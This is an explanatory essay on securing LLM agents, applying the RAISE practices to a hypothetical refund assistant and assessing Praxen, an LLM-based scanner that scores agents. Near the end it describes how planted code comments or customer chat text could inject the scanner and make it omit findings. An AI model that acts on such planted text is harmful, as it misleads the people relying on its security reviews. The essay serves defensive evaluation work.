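Detailed logs reduce customers' privacy. Customers will type their addresses into the chat, and some will say they are returning a product because of an illness. Aryan (2025), in *LLMOps*, distinguishes privacy, which is control over who knows what about a person, from security, which protects the information from theft and unauthorized access. Even if its logs are well protected, the shop can invade customers' privacy by keeping more than it needs. The shop could delete full conversations after 30 days unless an investigation needs them, and keep the tool-call records for longer with the personal details removed.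 An attack discovered in the third month would then be harder to reconstruct.

### Starting early and continuing

"Shift left" means moving security work toward the beginning of software development, which teams often picture as a line running from left to right. Wilson told ITSPmagazine that the slogan hurt application security by encouraging teams to test early and then stop thinking about security, which he called "a miserable failure".

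Wilson prefers the phrase "start early" because it doesn't imply finishing early. For him, the work begins in product management, when someone decides how much to rely on an imperfect model and what it may do without a person involved.

Wilson's advice suits LLM applications particularly well, because a vendor can replace the model and an employee can edit the returns policy, and either change can make an early test result out of date. However, he offers no data on the damage done by "shift left", and its supporters could reply that they never meant to abandon later checks.

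He also suggests thinking of the work as "education and evaluation" instead of development and testing. A team changes the model's instructions, examples or documents and measures whether the answers improve, because it can't correct an answer by editing one line of code. The shop might ask the model 200 questions about returns and count the correct answers. It could tolerate a few clumsy explanations but not a single disclosure of another customer's address. The refund service is ordinary software, so it still needs development and testing.

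Wilson builds these steps into DevSecOps by borrowing from two newer fields. MLOps covers the training, deployment and maintenance of machine learning models, and LLMOps adapts that work to language models. Packt's *Integrating MLSecOps with LLMOps* explains that LLMOps has to handle outputs that vary, prompts that attackers can exploit, and the large amount of outside text that RAG brings in. In TechRadar, Wilson adds steps such as choosing the model carefully, cleaning training data, securing the build pipeline and generating the ML-BOM automatically. A shop that doesn't train a model can apply the advice about cleaning data to its policy documents.

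The table applies all six practices to the shop's assistant. Wilson places decisions about scope in product management. His article also lists the steps for building an LLM application in order: model selection, data preparation, validation, deployment and monitoring. Dawson recommends analyzing threats during design. Some of the evidence comes from Praxen's documentation. The other placements, and all the triggers in the last column, are suggestions based on how the practices work, not part of Wilson's framework.

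| Stage | Main practice | Evidence to produce | Repeat when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product decision | Limit your domain | A list of permitted and excluded tasks, with a named owner | Someone proposes a new task or tool |
| Design | Balance your knowledge base; implement zero trust | A diagram of trust boundaries, a threat analysis and access rules | The assistant gains a data source or permission |
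| Build | Manage your supply chain | An SBOM and ML-BOM, pinned versions and review records | A component changes or someone reports a flaw in it |
| Test | Build an AI red team | Attacks, numbers of tries and successes, and the resulting changes | The model, prompt, tools or documents change |
| Release | Implement zero trust; monitor continuously | Working permission checks, a tested off switch and an incident plan | The shop releases a new version or admits more customers |
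| Operation | Monitor continuously | Searchable logs, alerts with named owners and incident reports | Behavior departs from the baseline or an incident occurs |

A single change can require the shop to revisit several rows. If the shop adds exchanges to the assistant's tasks, it needs a new product decision, new access rules, and red-team tests in which testers pose as customers and try to exchange a $40 kettle for a $400 coffee machine. A new model version may not need a new product decision, but it does need an updated ML-BOM, another round of red-team tests, and probably a new baseline.

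## Scoring an AI agent against the six practices

Wilson told SecureW2 that RAISE was an abstract checklist for its first year, but that he can now run a scan and get a score. The scan comes from Praxen, a free tool that Exabeam released on June 23, 2026. Exabeam (2026) presented Praxen as a way to check that an agent's tools, permissions and controls fit its job before the agent goes live.

Praxen is a skill for a coding agent, and most of its logic is written instructions to an LLM. According to its *Specification*, the developers chose this approach because deciding whether a file quietly extends an agent's reach beyond its job takes judgment, which they didn't think fixed rules could provide.

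### Running a scan

The operator first writes a Worker Remit, the document that tells Praxen what the agent is authorized to do. It covers the agent's mission, its permitted capabilities, what it must always or never do, whom it may communicate with, which actions need human approval, and when it must stop. For the shop's support assistant, the remit might include these rules:

- Look up orders only for the logged-in customer.
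- Never refund an order that arrived more than 30 days ago.
- Get an employee's approval for any refund over $200.
- Pass a question to an employee if the returns policy doesn't answer it.

Praxen can compare each of these with the code. An instruction like "use good judgment about refunds" would give it little to check, and Praxen's *Writing Worker Remits* warns that vague remits produce low-confidence findings.

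The shop should write down its policy rather than describe its code, because rules copied from the code would match it even where the code was wrong. Praxen can draft a remit from the agent's documentation, but drafts need checking. According to Praxen's changelog, an earlier version guessed at prohibitions and then reported Critical findings when agents broke them, even though the errors were in the remits.

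A precise remit can also authorize too much. If the shop's remit allowed refunds of any size without approval, an assistant could pay out $4,000 without exceeding its authority. Wilson's stock-trading assistant had the same problem. Praxen mainly checks whether an agent exceeds its job, so a product manager still has to decide whether the job is sensible.

Next, the operator gathers evidence. Praxen accepts source code, files from a running system, records of behavior such as chat transcripts, and documents such as red-team reports. The shop could supply its code and configuration, a week of tool-call logs and the results of its attack tests. The code alone would show little about whether anyone had attacked the assistant or read its logs.

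The operator then opens a session in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and tells it to run the skill on that folder. The model compares the evidence with the remit and writes a draft. Two ordinary Python programs do the arithmetic and turn the draft into a data file and a report. On the project's test agents, a scan usually takes 8 to 15 minutes.

Suppose the shop scans an early build in which the 30-day rule appears only in the prompt. Praxen should mark that rule as a "gap", meaning it found no matching control. The finding would include the quoted rule, the relevant file and line, a severity rating and a recommended fix, such as checking the delivery date in the refund service. Praxen might mark other rules as "verified", "partial", too vague to check, or impossible to verify from evidence.

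Each finding and category score also has a confidence level. High confidence means the evidence directly shows a control or its absence, medium means Praxen inferred it from indirect evidence, and low means there was little or no evidence. Praxen's *Interpreting Reports* gives the example of two agents that both score 1. The high-confidence score means the control is weak, while the low-confidence score means Praxen had too little evidence to assess it clearly, and the operator may only need to supply a missing document.

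### From findings to a number

Praxen scores each of the six practices from 0 to 5. (Wilson told SecureW2 "one to five", but the scale starts at zero.)

| Score | Label | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Absent | No evidence that the team has addressed the practice |
| 1 | Ad hoc | Informal or inconsistent measures |
| 2 | Partial | Some controls, with important gaps |
| 3 | Established | Documented controls in consistent use, with known gaps |
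| 4 | Strong | Comprehensive, actively managed controls with minor gaps |
| 5 | Exemplary | Automated, continuously tested controls that others could copy |

The overall score is a weighted average in which zero trust counts for 25% and each of the other five practices counts for 15%. Praxen's developers give zero trust the most weight because they think it covers the most ways to attack an agent and the gaps that attackers can exploit soonest. A planned control doesn't count toward the score until it ships.

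The shop's early build might receive these scores:

| Practice | Score | Weight | Points | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit your domain | 3 | 15% | 0.45 | Both tools match the remit |
| Balance your knowledge base | 2 | 15% | 0.30 | Approved policy documents, but unlabeled customer comments |
| Implement zero trust | 1 | 25% | 0.25 | Customers log in, but only the prompt limits refunds |
| Manage your supply chain | 3 | 15% | 0.45 | Pinned versions and a current SBOM |
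| Build an AI red team | 0 | 15% | 0.00 | No record of attack tests |
| Monitor continuously | 2 | 15% | 0.30 | Logged tool calls, but no alerts |
| **Overall** | | **100%** | **1.75** | |

The shop could raise its score to 2.50 by building proper permission checks, which might lift zero trust from 1 to 4. It could also reach 2.50 by raising its knowledge base, monitoring and supply chain scores to 4 and leaving zero trust at 1. The overall score would be the same, but with the second approach the assistant could still refund the 45-day-old kettle.

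In a more extreme case, an agent with a 4 in five practices and a 0 in zero trust would score 5 × 4 × 0.15 = 3.0. Praxen labels that score "Established", even though the agent has no zero-trust controls.

The developers know that an average can hide a low score in one category, and they always publish the category scores next to the overall one. A system with a 0 in zero trust can score at most 3.75 overall, since perfect scores in the other five practices give 5 × 5 × 0.15, but the developers warn in their documentation that it could score 4.0. They also write on the same page that zero trust "counts double", though its 25% weight is about 1.7 times the 15% given to each other practice. These mistakes don't affect the scores, because the software uses the stated weights.

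The report's layout could also mislead a hurried reader. The developers put the full scorecard at the end so that the score wouldn't influence how people read the findings, but they also print the overall score at the top. The shop would do better to set a minimum score for each practice, such as a 3 for zero trust before the assistant can issue refunds.

### Scores for 12 test agents

Praxen's developers test each new version on the same 12 agents. Praxen's RAISE Score Distribution Report gives the current reference scores, which come from scans of source code.

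| Agent | What it is | Zero trust | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes | General agent with a desktop app | 3 | 3.15 |
| yaah | Configuration and safety tool for coding agents | 2 | 2.30 |
| Aider | Pair-programming assistant | 2 | 2.15 |
| Deep Agents CLI | Tool for packaging and deploying agents | 2 | 2.15 |
| OpenHands | Software-engineering agent | 1 | 1.75 |
| LangChain SQL Agent | Toolkit for querying databases | 1 | 1.45 |
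| AutoGen Code Executor | Component that runs code for agents | 1 | 1.45 |
| Sweep | Agent that turns GitHub issues into code | 1 | 1.30 |
| OpenAI Customer Service | Sample code for a support agent | 0 | 1.20 |
| HelperBot | Deliberately vulnerable training assistant | 0 | 0.60 |
| Devika | Software-engineering agent | 0 | 0.60 |
| FinBot | Deliberately vulnerable invoice processor | 0 | 0.45 |

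The average score is 1.55. Without HelperBot and FinBot, whose makers built them to be insecure, it rises to 1.75, which is also the score of the shop's early build. Praxen's documentation describes 2.5 as a common result, but only Hermes scores that high.

These numbers don't measure how secure AI agents are in general, because the developers chose test agents that range from very weak to fairly strong, and most of them are tools for programmers. Some scans also cover only part of a product. For example, OpenHands has moved the core of its agent into separate packages, so its score of 1.75 covers only the software around that core.

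Wilson told SecureW2 that "there's nothing that really scores well", and the table mostly supports this. The 72 category scores include one 4 and no 5s. The table gives less support to his explanation, which is that the agents are general-purpose. Such agents should score low on limiting the domain, but that practice ties with supply chain for the highest average, at 2.25. The lowest averages are 1.00 for red teaming and 1.08 for zero trust.

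The remits may explain part of this, because the project wrote one for each test agent, and an agent with a broad job can still match a broad remit. The red-team average may be too low because companies don't always keep their test reports with their source code.

Wilson's complaint about sample code has better support. OpenAI's customer-service example comes with a development kit that includes guardrails and approval steps. According to Praxen's test notes, the example uses none of them and generates a random flight number. A developer who copied it for the shop would have to add the protections.

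An agent with the best score can still be unsafe. By default, Hermes runs the model's commands directly on the user's computer while reading untrusted web pages and email. Its makers disclose this in their security policy. Praxen also credits Hermes for its controls, including a list of blocked commands and pinned dependencies.

### How much the scores move

The same agent can get a different score on the next scan, because a model makes the judgments. Praxen's *Understanding Run-to-Run Variability* tells operators to expect overall scores within about 0.3 of the center, and occasionally 0.5. The shop's unchanged assistant could therefore score 2.05 instead of 1.75, which would change its label from "Ad hoc" to "Partial".

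A small disagreement about how to score a practice can shift the overall score. One point in zero trust changes it by 0.25, and one point in any other practice changes it by 0.15.

Scores vary most for agents with incomplete controls, because the score depends on how much credit the model gives those controls. The OpenAI example has scored from 0.6 to 1.8, depending largely on how much credit it got for features built into the development kit. The score for Hermes moved between 2.75 and 3.15, depending only on whether its default settings were rated a Critical or a High risk.

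The main findings are steadier, though details still change between scans. The developers report that Praxen found every Critical theme they expected in each of the 36 scans behind the current reference scores. Praxen's *Full Suite Run* (2026) describes a May test in which the model extracted 18 rules from a remit where an earlier scan had found 29.

An agent's score also depends on the model that does the scanning. When the developers moved from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, the average score rose by 0.22, although the scanning instructions stayed the same. They also switched from a single scan to the median of three, so the new model may not account for the whole increase. A team that rescans its agent with a newer model could mistake a similar increase for an improvement in the agent.

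The score also depends on which files are scanned. Sweep scores about 1.4 on the folders the project normally uses, but about 0.9 when the scan includes the code that receives outside requests. The shop should keep the model, the remit and the list of files the same whenever it compares scores. For a release decision, Praxen's developers recommend running three scans and reporting the median and the range. A single scan is enough for finding things to fix.

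### What a score leaves open

Praxen measures evidence of controls, and nobody has shown that agents with higher scores suffer fewer or smaller incidents. The project's tests compare new scans with earlier ones and set each agent's expected range from previous results, so they can show that Praxen is consistent, but not that its scores are right or that they predict incidents. The deliberately vulnerable agents offer a limited outside check, and both scored at or near the bottom, as they should.

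The scan is also open to prompt injection, because the model has to read the agent's files. An attacker could plant a comment in the code claiming that the security team had already verified the refund checks. If the shop supplied chat logs, a customer could also plant text for the scanner in a chat message. According to Praxen's specification, a compromised agent "has no ability to interfere with Praxen" because the scan runs in its own session. A separate session stops the agent from tampering with the scanning process, but it doesn't stop the model from reading planted text.

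Praxen's main protection here is its rule that every finding must cite evidence, such as a file and line number. An employee can use the citation to check whether a finding is real or a credited control exists. Citations don't help when an injection causes the model to omit a finding. The shop should have someone read the refund code whatever the score. It should also run the scan in a sandbox without access to the payment system.

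Praxen can lose findings even without an attacker. On a large project, Claude Code may fill its context window partway through a scan and summarize its earlier work. Praxen still produces a report, but it may be missing findings from early in the scan. Praxen saves a draft to make recovery easier, and its developers recommend scanning large projects one folder at a time.

Scanning real logs also raises a privacy question. Exabeam's *Open source security for an increasingly agentic world* explains that Praxen keeps its reports on the user's computer and sends nothing to Exabeam automatically. But the coding agent may send what it reads to the company that runs its model, so the shop should remove customers' names and addresses from the logs before scanning them.

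The weights are a judgment, but they make little difference to these results. With equal weights, the shop's score would be 1.83 instead of 1.75. The 12 test agents would stay in the same order, except that Sweep would tie with the OpenAI example. Combining the six scores into one matters much more than how Praxen weights them.

Exabeam's commercial interest is another reason to read the category scores and findings closely. Exabeam was already selling Agent Behavior Analytics when it released Praxen, so it did not launch a new paid product alongside it. SiliconANGLE's *Exabeam targets AI agent risk with connected, AI-driven security workflows* (2026) covered a release with those features in January. The week after Praxen came out, Exabeam added support for Claude to its paid tools, as Lagonsin's *Exabeam expands AI agent security tools with Claude* (2026) reported.

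Most of the test agents score poorly for monitoring, which Exabeam sells. *Exabeam launches open-source Praxen to verify AI agents* (Tarre, 2026) points out that vendors are competing to define the standards for this kind of checking. Users have some protection, because Praxen works without any Exabeam product and its open-source license lets anyone inspect or change the instructions and weights. There is still little evidence from users. The launch statement quotes one, the chief executive of Medigram, who called the results "a precise engineering roadmap".

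### Whether RAISE has kept up with agents

*A CISO's Guide to Securing LLMs* summarizes a review in which Yadav wanted practical exercises, coverage of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and more on agents. Praxen fills much of the gap on agents and MCP. According to its *OWASP Gen AI Security*, Praxen classifies findings under OWASP's separate top ten for agents, which includes poisoned memory and insecure messages between agents. When it finds a configuration file for an MCP server, it also applies a checklist based on OWASP's guide to building such servers.

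Two of the test agents exercise that checklist. In yaah, the developers expect Praxen to report that the configuration starts an outside MCP server without pinning its version, and that calls to MCP tools bypass yaah's safety checks and don't appear in its log. Findings this specific would help a developer who knew the general advice about supply chains and monitoring but hadn't thought to apply it to MCP.

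Praxen is less useful to readers who want exercises. It comes with a beginner's guide to scanning FinBot, and a reader could get useful practice in reading code and fixing controls by repairing one of FinBot's flaws and scanning it again to see whether the finding disappears. This doesn't teach anyone to attack an agent, because Praxen examines evidence and doesn't carry out attacks, which are a red team's job.

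Wilson's remark that the process "survived pretty well" is fair insofar as Praxen can sort problems with agent memory and MCP servers under the six practices without adding a seventh. But almost any new risk can fit under a heading as broad as "implement zero trust." Much of Praxen's detailed advice on agents comes from OWASP documents published after the book, so a developer using the 2024 checklist would also need those documents.
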